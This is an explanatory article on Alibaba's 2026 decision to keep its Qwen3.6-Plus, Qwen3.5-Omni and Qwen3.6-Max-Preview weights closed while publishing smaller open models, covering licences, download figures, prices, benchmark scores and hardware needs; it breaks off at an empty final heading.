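# Alibaba's 2026 turn to closed flagship AI models, and what other Chinese labs did

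## Open weights, hosted models and the rise of Qwen

On 2 April 2026 the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba released its latest flagship language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as an online service that users could not download. Ding (2026) reported in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* that it was the company's third closed model in three days. The releases drew attention because Qwen owed much of its worldwide popularity to being downloadable, and because many other Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, preferred to give their models away to win users.

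### What a downloader has that a customer lacks

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they contain whatever the model has learned. A "7B" in a model's name means seven billion weights. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, the model is closed, and a customer's software sends text and gets text back through an API, the interface that a hosted service offers to other programs. If the developer posts the file for anyone to download, the model is open-weight.

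Someone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, so a hospital's records or a bank's source code need not be sent to an outside company. They can train it further on their own examples, which changes the weights. (Providers of closed models sometimes sell this kind of retraining too, but the result stays on the provider's servers.) They can also study what happens inside the network as it produces an answer, whereas an API customer sees only the answer. A downloaded model keeps working unchanged, while the provider of a hosted model can raise the price, swap in a different version or switch the model off.

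Large models need powerful hardware. Alibaba's flagship of February 2026, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, is an 807-gigabyte download, as Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.5*, or about two bytes for each of its 397 billion weights. Unsloth, which republishes models in compressed form, offered copies ranging from 94 to 462 gigabytes. These store the weights less precisely, which reduces their accuracy somewhat. Few people own a machine that can run even the smallest copy, so many users of large open-weight models rent access from third-party hosts, companies that run someone else's published weights. In daily use this is much like using a closed model, except that several hosts can offer the same model and customers can still buy the hardware to run it themselves.

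The "A17B" in that name marks a mixture-of-experts model, which splits much of its network into blocks called experts and picks a few of them to process each token (a unit of text, often part of a word). All 397 billion weights have to be in memory, but only 17 billion are used for any one token. The computation required is therefore closer to that of a 17-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. This design suits a host, which can spread the memory over thousands of customers, much better than it suits a hobbyist.

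Hosts and closed providers both usually charge by the token. Qwen3.5-Plus, Alibaba's own hosted version of the same model, cost 40 cents per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. Cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and need not process again, cost 4 cents per million tokens. A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer would therefore cost about two-thirds of a cent. The cost grows when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task step by step, because it must process the growing record of its work again at every step.

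Alibaba, like most of the industry, calls its downloadable models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept this usage. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), published by the Initiative, argues that users who have the weights but not the training data or code cannot fully audit or change a system, so the developer's choices become everyone's defaults. The Initiative's standard, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires the code and detailed information about the data. It does not require every dataset, partly because the law on what counts as public domain or fair use differs between countries, and a developer that may use a text cannot always assure others that they may too. Qwen3.5 still falls well short of this standard because Alibaba disclosed neither its training data nor its methods.

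A business building a product will probably care more about the licence than about the missing data. The open Qwen3.5 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for ordinary software in 2004. It lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the work without paying or asking, provided they pass on the licence and its notices and mark the files they changed. They don't have to publish their changes. Alibaba cannot revoke the licence for anyone who follows its terms, even if it decides not to publish its next model.

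### From Qwen-7B to Qwen3.5

Alibaba began publishing weights in August 2023, four months after it introduced its language model Tongyi Qianwen. It released two smaller versions of that model, Qwen-7B and a chat variant, and was the first Chinese technology giant to publish weights, according to TechNode (2023). Alibaba's own licence let researchers use the models freely, as could companies with fewer than 100 million monthly active users. This limit excluded few companies other than Alibaba's largest rivals.

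Until early 2025, Meta's Llama models dominated the field, the French company Mistral competed in Europe, and Qwen was "not yet popular", as the software company Red Hat (2026) recalled. Meta offered Llama in a handful of sizes, while Alibaba offered a wider range. The Qwen team's model card for Qwen1.5, released in early 2024, lists eight sizes from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, one of them a small mixture-of-experts model. With Qwen2, in June 2024, the team replaced its custom licence with Apache 2.0 on every model except the 72B. *Qwen2-VL* (Willison, 2024) traces this change. The Decoder reported that the team expected the more permissive terms to speed up commercial use around the world.

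Qwen2.5 followed in September 2024, and the team announced it on Alibaba Cloud's site as possibly "the largest opensource release in history". It included seven general models, along with separate models for programming and mathematics. The Qwen team had found that users wanted models of 10 to 30 billion parameters for production work and of about 3 billion for phones, so it added open models at those sizes. Alibaba was already restricting access to some models, however. The 3B and 72B models were free to download but required special arrangements for commercial use, according to *More, Better Open Source Options*, and Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Turbo were available only through the API.

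Lambert and Brand (2026), who track open models for the newsletter Interconnects, survey about 1,500 language models in *The ATOM Report* and treat Qwen2.5 as the pivotal release. After it, developers increasingly built their own models on Qwen rather than Llama or Mistral.

Then, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the release went viral. Other Chinese companies responded by releasing more on Hugging Face, the American company whose website has been the main place to share open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models. Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring review, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold. Baidu and MiniMax had both favoured closed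 models until then.

Alibaba had already been publishing weights for seventeen months when DeepSeek released R1. Chinese open models had also already passed American ones on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote. They did so in December 2024 with an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. R1 made it normal for Chinese labs to publish their best models, and Qwen now had domestic rivals for the same downloaders. When Qwen3 appeared in April 2025, Ding (2025) covered it under the headline *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*.

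Llama 4, which Meta released in the same month as Qwen3, did not hold developers' interest. By Lambert and Brand's count, China's open models overtook America's in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and Qwen alone passed Llama that September, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Also in September, Alibaba released its first trillion-parameter model, Qwen3-Max, and kept it closed, like earlier models in its top "Max" tier.

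Before 2026, Alibaba's best model was not always downloadable, but its open models kept catching up. On 16 February 2026 Alibaba (2026) published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and stated that it matched the much larger Qwen3-Max. Seven smaller open models completed the family, down to 0.8 billion parameters. The 9B version ran on a consumer laptop and beat an OpenAI open-weight model more than ten times its size on many language tests, though not on reasoning or coding. The hosted Qwen3.5-Plus was the same 397B model with web search, a tool for running code and a context window of one million tokens, compared with 256,000 for the downloadable version without extension. Customers of the Plus service were therefore paying for convenience and could download the weights if they chose to leave. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus when it launched six weeks later, although Alibaba Cloud (2026)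 promised that selected Qwen3.6 models in "developer-friendly sizes" would still be open.

### What the download figures count

By March 2026 people and programs had downloaded Qwen language models 942.1 million times, according to Lambert and Brand. That was nearly twice Llama's 476.0 million and more than four-fifths of the total for all the Chinese models they track. February alone brought 153.6 million, against 71.2 million for the next eight major developers combined. The launch of Qwen3.5 that month may have swollen the figure, as they caution, but in December 2025, with no such launch, Qwen's 87.5 million still exceeded the 61.3 million of eight leading rivals together. (Alibaba's later claim of more than 3 billion downloads in six months, which Fortune (2026) carried that August, covers its open-weight models generally and does not continue this series.)

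The usual figure for models made by retraining, compressing or merging Qwen weights comes from Hugging Face, which counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, more than for Google and Meta combined. The count rises to over 200,000 if it includes every model tagged Qwen. Many of these probably get little use, since about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Lambert and Brand exclude compressed re-uploads and models with five downloads or fewer, and still find that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024.

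Download counts need more careful interpretation than derivative counts. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain small files, by default a settings file called config.json. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it, so a program that checks whether its copy of a model is up to date can register as a download. Software projects' automatic tests, which often run many times a day, also add one to the count each time they load a small model. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) calls the measure "very noisy" but uses it for lack of a better one.

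Small models suit testing and tinkering, and Qwen is strongest in that category. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as often as all models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Qwen's large open models are downloaded far less. By late May, Qwen3-0.6B had reached 108 million downloads and the flagship Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had reached 3.8 million, though the flagship came out ten months later. DeepSeek led among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. Alibaba could therefore withhold its largest models and directly risk very little of its download total, as long as it kept publishing small ones.

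People did download the flagship. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth-placed model in its size class at the same age. Thirty days after release, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 10.1 on this measure, while GLM-5, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 20.2.

Each download of a large model also accounts for more use than a download of a small one, because a host can fetch the weights once and serve thousands of customers from that copy, and a company can do the same for its staff. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope in China. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosted models, measures usage instead, and its ranking is quite different. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens that went to leading open models. Xiaomi had 27.2%, with a model that it had released only the month before and that hardly appeared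 in the download figures. Llama's share fell from 37.4% to zero within seven months of 2025, though it remained second in cumulative downloads. OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most-used open models each month, which may understate the use of a family like Qwen, whose use is spread over dozens of sizes. Still, Lambert and Brand's finding that downloads and usage follow the same broad trend holds better for countries than for individual companies.

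Download counts are an especially poor measure of income. Anyone can use an Apache-licensed model without paying Alibaba, and a third-party host that charges for access to the model keeps the fee. Open models accounted for 20% of tokens used but only 4% of revenue, according to 2026 Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative.

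## What Alibaba released and withheld in spring 2026

Between 30 March and 22 April 2026, Alibaba launched five general-purpose Qwen models. It withheld the weights of three and published those of the other two, which were both much smaller than the 397-billion-parameter open-weight model it had released in February.

| Date | Model | Access | Licence for the weights | Was the predecessor open? |
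|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Qwen3.5-Omni | Hosted only | None | Yes (Qwen3-Omni) |
| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | Hosted only | None | In effect, yes: Qwen3.5-Plus was the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with extras |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 | Yes (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) |
| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Hosted only | None | No (Qwen3-Max) |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | Download or hosted | Apache 2.0 | Yes (Qwen3.5-27B) |

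Reports disagree about two of these dates. Sites date Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 2, 16 or 17 April; noze's *Qwen3.6*, for example, gives the 17th. The correct date is 16 April, according to the news log that Qwen (2026) keeps on GitHub. 2 April is the date for Qwen3.6-Plus, the first model of the series. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the price list LLM Reference gives 30 March and CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Plus, targeting agentic coding* gives 31 March. It may already have been 31 March in Beijing when the model was released. The later date fits Ding's count of three closed models in three days, the third being the image generator Wan2.7-Image.

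### Qwen3.5-Omni

An "omni" model takes in text, pictures, sound and video, and replies in text or speech. Qwen3-Omni, which Alibaba published in September 2025, had 30 billion parameters. The Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives its successor's size as "hundreds of billions of parameters", without an exact number.

The model consists of two networks, the Thinker and the Talker. The Thinker takes the user's input and writes a text answer. The Talker starts producing speech before that answer is complete. It receives the Thinker's words as they appear, along with the Thinker's internal representation of the conversation, and produces audio codes that a small decoder turns into sound. Text and speech advance at different rates, which led to skipped words and garbled numbers in earlier systems. To prevent this, the Qwen team puts text and speech tokens into a single stream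 and never lets the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens exceed the ratio for the whole utterance. The team calculates that the larger Plus version can start to answer a spoken question in 0.44 seconds and the smaller Flash version in 0.24.

The audio encoder produces only 6.25 tokens per second of sound, so ten hours of recording take up 225,000 tokens and fit in the model's 256,000-token context window. The model recognises speech in 113 languages and dialects, compared with 19 for Qwen3-Omni, and generates speech in 36. It can also write software from a filmed demonstration. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* describes it building a working game of Snake from a spoken description and a video clip, a skill the Qwen team had not specifically trained.

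Developers could use the model through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's API platform, and anyone could try it in the Qwen Chat app. The Qwen team also put demonstrations on Hugging Face and ModelScope, but these let visitors use the model without downloading it. LLM Reference lists the Plus version at $0.40 per million input tokens and $4.80 per million output tokens, twice the output price of Qwen3.5-Plus. CloudPrice's *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime* lists the live conversation version at $2.10 for input and $16.50 for output.

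When Qwen3.5-Omni launched, The Decoder noted that Alibaba had not published weights or named a licence "yet". Qwen has since added several newer collections of open models to its Hugging Face page, which still offers Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni but not Qwen3.5-Omni. Alibaba did publish a technical report that covers the model's architecture, the 100 million hours of audio-visual material used in training and the measured response times, so a competitor could borrow the design but would have to pay for the training.

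### Qwen3.6-Plus

Qwen3.6-Plus mattered to more people because it was Alibaba's new general model for text, images and video. Alibaba built it mainly for agentic coding, in which a model plans a programming job, edits files, runs tests and corrects its own mistakes. It can also turn a screenshot or hand-drawn sketch of a web page into working code. Its context window holds a million tokens, enough for a sizeable software project. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3.6-Plus*, describes a new setting that keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, which the service otherwise discards. The Qwen team recommends the setting for agents because it makes their decisions more consistent and often saves tokens, since the model doesn't have to repeat the same reasoning.

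Alibaba called Qwen3.6-Plus "China's most capable model for programming", and Caixin Global's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) ranks it with Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, on tests of programming and agent work. The scores in the launch post are Alibaba's own. The Qwen team used in-house agent software for the SWE-bench tests, in which a model repairs faults in real software. It also corrected tasks it considered faulty in one of these tests, SWE-bench Pro, but ran every competing model on the corrected version. Alibaba had created two of the other tests itself and had not yet made them public.

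Alibaba offered the model in Qwen Chat and through Model Studio, which had servers in Beijing, Singapore and Virginia. Alibaba Cloud also said it would add the model to the Qwen app and to Wukong, a service that automates office tasks for companies. Model Studio accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so programmers could use Alibaba's model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by changing a few settings. Users of Qwen Code, Alibaba's equivalent tool, got 1,000 free calls a day.

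In China, Qwen3.6-Plus cost 2 yuan ($0.29) per million input tokens and 12 yuan per million output tokens. *Qwen3.6-Plus*, a listing by the reseller XAIRouter, gives higher rates of 8 and 48 yuan once the input exceeds 256,000 tokens. If the higher rate applies to the whole request, as the listing suggests, reading 250,000 tokens costs 0.5 yuan and reading 270,000 costs 2.16 yuan. An agent working on a large project can easily exceed that threshold. The same reseller lists Qwen3.5-Plus at 0.8 and 4.8 yuan, so the new model's base price was 2.5 times as high. The new model was also better, so the increase alone doesn't show that Alibaba charged more because nobody else could host it. But no other company ran Qwen3.6-Plus's weights, so customers who found it too expensive couldn't look for another host, as they could with Qwen3.5-Plus.

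That depends on Qwen3.6-Plus having no open counterpart under another name. Its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus, had one, the 397B model, but the research institute Epoch AI still classes Qwen3.5-Plus as "closed weights" in its model database, under the entry *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*. A count based on such labels would show closed Plus models in both February and April, and would miss the change from a model with an open counterpart to one without.

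Alibaba released no open counterpart to Qwen3.6-Plus. In the model's launch post, the company gave no parameter count, mentioned no downloadable version and promised only that "smaller-scale variants" would follow. Qwen's Qwen3.6 collection on Hugging Face, last updated on 22 April, contains only the 35B-A3B and 27B models, each with a compressed copy. The Qwen team contrasts its open models with "the API-accessible Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview" in *Qwen3.6-27B*, the Alibaba Cloud post that introduced the 27B model.

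### The models that Alibaba did publish

Alibaba had promised the smaller variants "in the coming days", but the first, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, took two weeks. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, this mixture-of-experts model also powered a cheaper hosted service, Qwen3.6-Flash. The model card for Unsloth's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* likewise describes Qwen3.5-Flash as the hosted version of an open model. Flash customers could therefore still leave Alibaba's service and run the same model elsewhere, which Plus customers no longer could.

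The 27B, a dense model, followed six days later. The Qwen team described its size as the one "the community has been asking for most". By Alibaba's figures, it beat February's 397B model on the main coding tests. Alibaba kept the Apache 2.0 licence of the open Qwen3.5 models for both new models.

Alibaba released fewer open models in the Qwen3.6 series than in Qwen3.5. It released the weights of the largest Qwen3.5 model on 16 February, and all eight sizes were available by 2 March, fourteen days later. Alibaba published its first open Qwen3.6 model fourteen days after launching Qwen3.6-Plus. The Qwen3.6 series never included a successor to the 122B-A10B, which sat between the small models and the flagship, or to the four models of 9 billion parameters and below that could run on a laptop or a phone. On Hugging Face, a user's question about when the 122B was coming received 29 reactions.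 When the 35B appeared, Alibaba Cloud wrote that the company "remains committed to expanding the Qwen3.6 open-source family", but it added only the 27B after that.

A desire to keep its best work for paying customers does not easily explain, alone, why Alibaba left out the small models, because a 4B model does not compete with Qwen3.6-Plus for business. The Qwen team may have thought the small Qwen3.5 models, then only a month old, were still good enough, or it may have had less time for small models.

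Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, an unfinished version of its next top-tier model, between the two open releases. The Qwen team had introduced Qwen3.6-Plus as "the hosted model", which leaves some room for a later release of the weights. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* instead describes the forthcoming model as "our next proprietary model". Users could try the preview in Qwen's chat service, but API access was at first "coming soon".

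### The reasons Alibaba gave

Alibaba said little about why it withheld weights, and nothing that explains the decision on Qwen3.6-Plus. For Qwen3.5-Omni, Alibaba Cloud cited Hugging Face download figures, which it said showed that the Omni series was relatively unpopular with developers. The South China Morning Post reported this explanation, and Hwang summarised the article for the Korean outlet DigitalToday.

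That may well be true, even though Qwen3-Omni led the site's list of trending models soon after its release, as Jiang reported in September 2025 in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Omni tops Hugging Face AI ranking as Chinese open systems flourish*. A model can top a trending list for a few days on a burst of attention and still end up with few regular users. Even fewer people would probably have been able to run the new Omni model. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-Omni takes up about 60 gigabytes, while a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes up several hundred.

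But Alibaba also withheld the series' Flash version, which the technical report describes as substantially smaller than Plus. Low demand is a reason to expect few complaints about a closed model, but it doesn't explain what Alibaba gained by closing it. The company had already trained the model, and posting the files would have cost little.

The other explanation came from Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, who wrote on X that building a flagship with state-of-the-art performance was always the top priority. He considered releasing smaller, less competitive models not particularly important or urgent. This fits the order of releases in April, when the flagship came first, two open models followed some weeks later, and the smallest sizes were not released. But it does not explain why the flagship was closed, since Alibaba had the same priority when it published the previous flagship's weights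 the day it launched in February. Zheng was also writing under his own name, not announcing company policy.

The promise of "developer-friendly sizes" is the closest Alibaba came to stating a policy. It implies that open models are for people who run them on their own hardware, few of whom can run a model with 397 billion parameters. It leaves out third-party hosts and larger companies, which can run a model that large and are also the most likely to buy Qwen3.6-Plus if they have no open model of that size to run.

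Ding thought Alibaba had a commercial reason to close its models, since it could keep more control and charge more of its users. The Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* quotes a person familiar with the company's strategy, who complained that the Qwen team's work on open models "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". The same person expected Alibaba to keep publishing advanced open models in some areas. Alibaba declined to comment.

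### Earlier closed models, and what changed

In April the newsletter ChinaTalk published *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, which gave the two hosted Qwen models as its first examples of a broad shift. In *Alibaba’s New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source*, OODA Loop took Qwen3.5-Omni alone as a sign that Alibaba might be changing its strategy. Some reports went further and called Qwen3.6-Max-Preview Alibaba's first closed flagship.

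That last claim is wrong by more than a year. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, and offered it only as a hosted service. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, was also closed, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reported at the time. A later article in the same newsletter, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, dates the closed top tier to "late 2025", which overlooks Qwen2.5-Max. Alibaba had also released open and closed models side by side before. On the day in September 2025 that Alibaba published the open Qwen3-Omni, Willison noted that a new speech model, Qwen3-TTS-Flash, was available only through the API.

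Until April 2026, though, Alibaba followed each closed model within months with an open one that performed about as well. Qwen3-235B-A22B came three months after Qwen2.5-Max, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B five months after Qwen3-Max. Just before the Qwen3.6-Plus launch, Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* still recommended Qwen3-Max as the "most capable" model but called the text performance of Qwen3.5-Plus "comparable".

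Alibaba broke that pattern with Qwen3.6-Plus, withholding its weights after publishing those behind the previous Plus service. It also withheld the weights of its new Omni model, after two open generations. The Max tier stayed closed, and the Flash tier kept its open version. The largest open model in Alibaba's newest general series went from 397 billion parameters to 35 billion. People could keep using the February release under its Apache licence, but anyone who wanted a Plus model newer than version 3.5 had to become an Alibaba customer.

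## Qwen3.6-Max-Preview compared with the open Qwen3.6 models

Alibaba released two small Qwen3.6 models for download and offered Plus and Max-Preview only through its own service. The closed models' advantage over the open ones varies a good deal from one test to another.

### What customers got with Max-Preview

Max-Preview was the most expensive of the four models, but it reads only text, while the other three also take images and video. Its context window is about a quarter the size of Plus's.

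| Model | Weights | Input | Context window (tokens) | Alibaba's price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Preview | Closed | Text | 262,000 | $1.30 / $7.80 |
| Plus | Closed | Text, images, video | 1 million | $0.50 / $3.00 |
| 27B | Open | Text, images, video | 262,000 | $0.60 / $3.60 |
| 35B-A3B | Open | Text, images, video | 262,000 | $0.38 / $2.25 |

The 35B-A3B price comes from *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. Artificial Analysis also tracks Plus and the 27B. The Max-Preview price is the one LLM Gateway, a reseller, lists for Alibaba Cloud before a 20% discount.

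Alibaba charged more to run the open 27B than to run Plus, even though Plus is the better model. This is probably because the 27B is dense, so it uses all 27 billion of its weights for each token. Plus is probably a mixture-of-experts model like its predecessor, which used only 17 billion per token.

As with Plus, people could use Max-Preview in Alibaba's chat site, Qwen Studio, or through Model Studio in OpenAI's or Anthropic's request format. None of this set it apart from the open models. SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for running downloaded models, also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch an application between Max-Preview and an open model by changing little more than an address and a model name. Max-Preview also had Plus's preserve_thinking setting, which keeps earlier reasoning, and Alibaba trained the 27B to use it too. According to Alibaba's model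 card for the 27B, the setting can also reduce the computation needed to run the model, because the server can reuse more of its work from earlier turns.

Alibaba did not publish Max-Preview's size. OpenRouter's *Qwen* listing gives about one trillion parameters, without a source. Qwen3-Max has about that many parameters, so the figure may have been carried over from it.

### The six tests it led

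Alibaba Cloud reported that Max-Preview had the top score on six tests of programming and agent work, four of them designed by outsiders. SWE-bench Pro gives a model a real software project with a bug or a missing feature, and the model has to write a change that passes the project's tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. SkillsBench measures how well an agent uses "skills", written instructions for a particular kind of work. SciCode contains programming problems from scientific research.

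Alibaba made the other two benchmarks itself. QwenClawBench imitates the jobs people give to OpenClaw, an agent program that users run on their own machines. In QwenWebBench, models build websites, games and animations from requests in English or Chinese. Software displays the results, an AI judge assesses their code and appearance, and Alibaba converts the judgements into ratings like those used in chess.

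Alibaba designed QwenClawBench, so a win on it is weak evidence, and the test barely separates strong models. In Alibaba's table for the 27B, five of the six models score between 51.8 and 53.4 on it. The 35B-A3B scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on QwenClawBench but 7.5 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind as SWE-bench Pro.

The lead on SWE-bench Pro also looks thin. *Qwen 3.6 Max Preview* (2026), a developer guide, lists a score of 57.3% for Max-Preview, while Alibaba's table for the 27B lists 57.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The guide also says Max-Preview surpassed the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the text of Alibaba's announcement mentions neither.

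Max-Preview's improvement over Plus was clearer. Alibaba reported gains of 9.9 points on SkillsBench, 6.3 on SciCode, 5.0 on NL2Repo, 3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.3 on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. Max-Preview still did not rank first on NL2Repo, where a model writes a whole software project from a description.

Zhitong Finance's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.6-Max preview version* (2026) gives the SciCode gain as 10.8 points. Alibaba's lower figure is probably correct, because Artificial Analysis ran SciCode itself and scored Max-Preview at 46.9%, according to the model directory LLMBase, and Plus at 40.7%, a difference of 6.2 points.

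Other results from Artificial Analysis are less favorable to Max-Preview. It tied with Plus at 43.9% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a related set of command-line tasks, and at 69.7% on reasoning over long documents. On a test in which agents handle telephone-company customers, Plus scored 97.7% and Max-Preview 95.9%. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work, Max-Preview scored 51.8 and Plus 50. Zhitong Finance reported that this made Max-Preview the highest-ranked Chinese model at the time, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7.

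### How far behind the open models were

Alibaba reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 78.8% for the closed Plus model, according to LM Market Cap, and 77.2% for the open 27B. It used the same agent software, settings and context length for both, so the scores can be compared directly.

The test has 500 tasks, so Plus solved 394 and the 27B solved 386. If the tasks are a random sample of repair jobs, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, more than the 1.6-point gap between them. Both models worked on the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of eight tasks is still too small to establish that Plus is better at this work.

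The software around the model may matter more than the choice between the 27B and Plus. In a post on the 27B's Hugging Face page, *90.0% on SWE-bench Verified using Qwen3.6-27B-FP8*, a user reports that score for a compressed copy on consumer graphics cards. That is 12.8 points above Alibaba's own result for the model, or eight times the 1.6-point gap between the 27B and Plus. Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare, and the same set-up might raise Plus's score too, but a programmer who downloads the 27B clearly has ways to close that gap without switching to Plus.

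In February, downloaders and Plus customers had the same flagship model, which scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In April, Plus customers got a model that scored 2.6 points higher, while downloaders got one that scored only 1.0 point higher.

| Test | Run by | 35B-A3B (open) | 27B (open) | February's 397B (open) | Plus (closed) | Max-Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Alibaba | 73.4 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 78.8 | – |
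| SWE-bench Pro | Alibaba | 49.5 | 53.5 | 50.9 | – | 57.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Alibaba | 51.5 | 59.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 65.4 |
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 43.5 | 45.8 | – | 50 | 51.8 |
| Coding Index | Artificial Analysis | 35.1 | 36.5 | – | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Agentic Index | Artificial Analysis | 65.1 | 64.5 | – | 70.8 | – |

The Terminal-Bench score for Plus comes from APIYI, a reseller. Adding the gain that Alibaba reported to that score gives the Max-Preview score. The three Artificial Analysis indices for Plus, the 27B and the 35B-A3B come from Design for Online's *Qwen* listings.

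The closed models have a larger lead in Artificial Analysis' tests than in Alibaba's. Plus is 1.6 to 2.3 points ahead of the 27B on the two Alibaba coding tests that cover both, but 6.4 points ahead on the Coding Index. This may be because Alibaba tuned its small models for the best-known coding tests, so that a larger model's advantage shows more clearly on other tasks. SciCode also requires scientific knowledge, which favours a model with more weights to store it in.

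The gap may have narrowed since April. Artificial Analysis has revised its index to use harder tests, and scores have fallen. LLMBase now lists Max-Preview at 40.0, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists the 27B at 38. If both figures come from the same version of the index, the 27B is two points behind Max-Preview, compared with six in April.

The small models fall furthest behind on knowledge. The 27B scores lower than February's flagship on all four general-knowledge tests in Alibaba's table. It scores 66.0 against 70.4 on SuperGPQA, and 56.1 against 67.1 on SimpleVQA, which tests factual knowledge about pictures. On MMLU-Pro, a wide-ranging set of exam questions, the 27B scores 86.2 and the old flagship 87.8, while Plus scores 88.5 according to the benchmark site Codesota. A company that needs a knowledgeable model can still run the old flagship, which is only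 0.7 points behind Plus on MMLU-Pro.

These tests leave out much of what a customer might pay for. Alibaba capped the context at 200,000 tokens in the SWE-bench tests, so Plus could not benefit from its larger window. Users can extend the 27B's window to about a million tokens, but the common programs for running it apply the extension to texts of every length, which can make the model worse on short ones. Passing a project's tests is also weak evidence that a programmer would want to maintain the code.

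Average scores can also hide unreliability. On Claw-Eval, another agent test, the 35B-A3B averages 68.7 but scores 50.0 when a task counts as solved only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. The 27B drops less, from 72.4 to 60.6, and slightly outscores Claude Opus 4.5 on the stricter measure. The stricter score is more useful to a company that leaves an agent to work unattended.

### What it takes to run them

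The full 27B is a 55.6-gigabyte download, about a fourteenth the size of February's flagship. Willison ran a copy on his own computer that Unsloth had compressed to 16.8 gigabytes by storing most of the weights in about four bits each instead of sixteen. Unsloth's page for the compressed copies, *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, lists 1.6 million downloads in a month. Alibaba's scores are for the uncompressed model.

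A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In 48 of the 27B's 64 layers, this memory stays the same size regardless of the text's length. The other 16 layers store something for every token, and the dimensions in the model card imply about 64 kilobytes per token at normal precision. Willison allowed for 65,536 tokens, which need 4.3 gigabytes. With the compressed weights, the total is 21 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. Alibaba advises a context window of at least 128,000 tokens to leave room for reasoning. That brings the total to about 25 gigabytes, which fills the card completely unless the user also compresses the working memory.

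The 35B-A3B needs more memory than the 27B but much less computation, because it uses only 3 billion of its weights for each token, a ninth as many. It therefore generates text faster on the same hardware. A compressed version on FriendliAI's site used 9.8 gigabytes on each of four AMD gaming cards and produced 65 to 71 tokens per second, faster than most people read. The maker of that version had checked its quality only by looking at its output.

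Serving a whole company takes more hardware. Alibaba's sample commands for Qwen3.6-27B split the model across eight graphics processors, so it can use its full context window and serve many users at once.

### Who would pay for the difference

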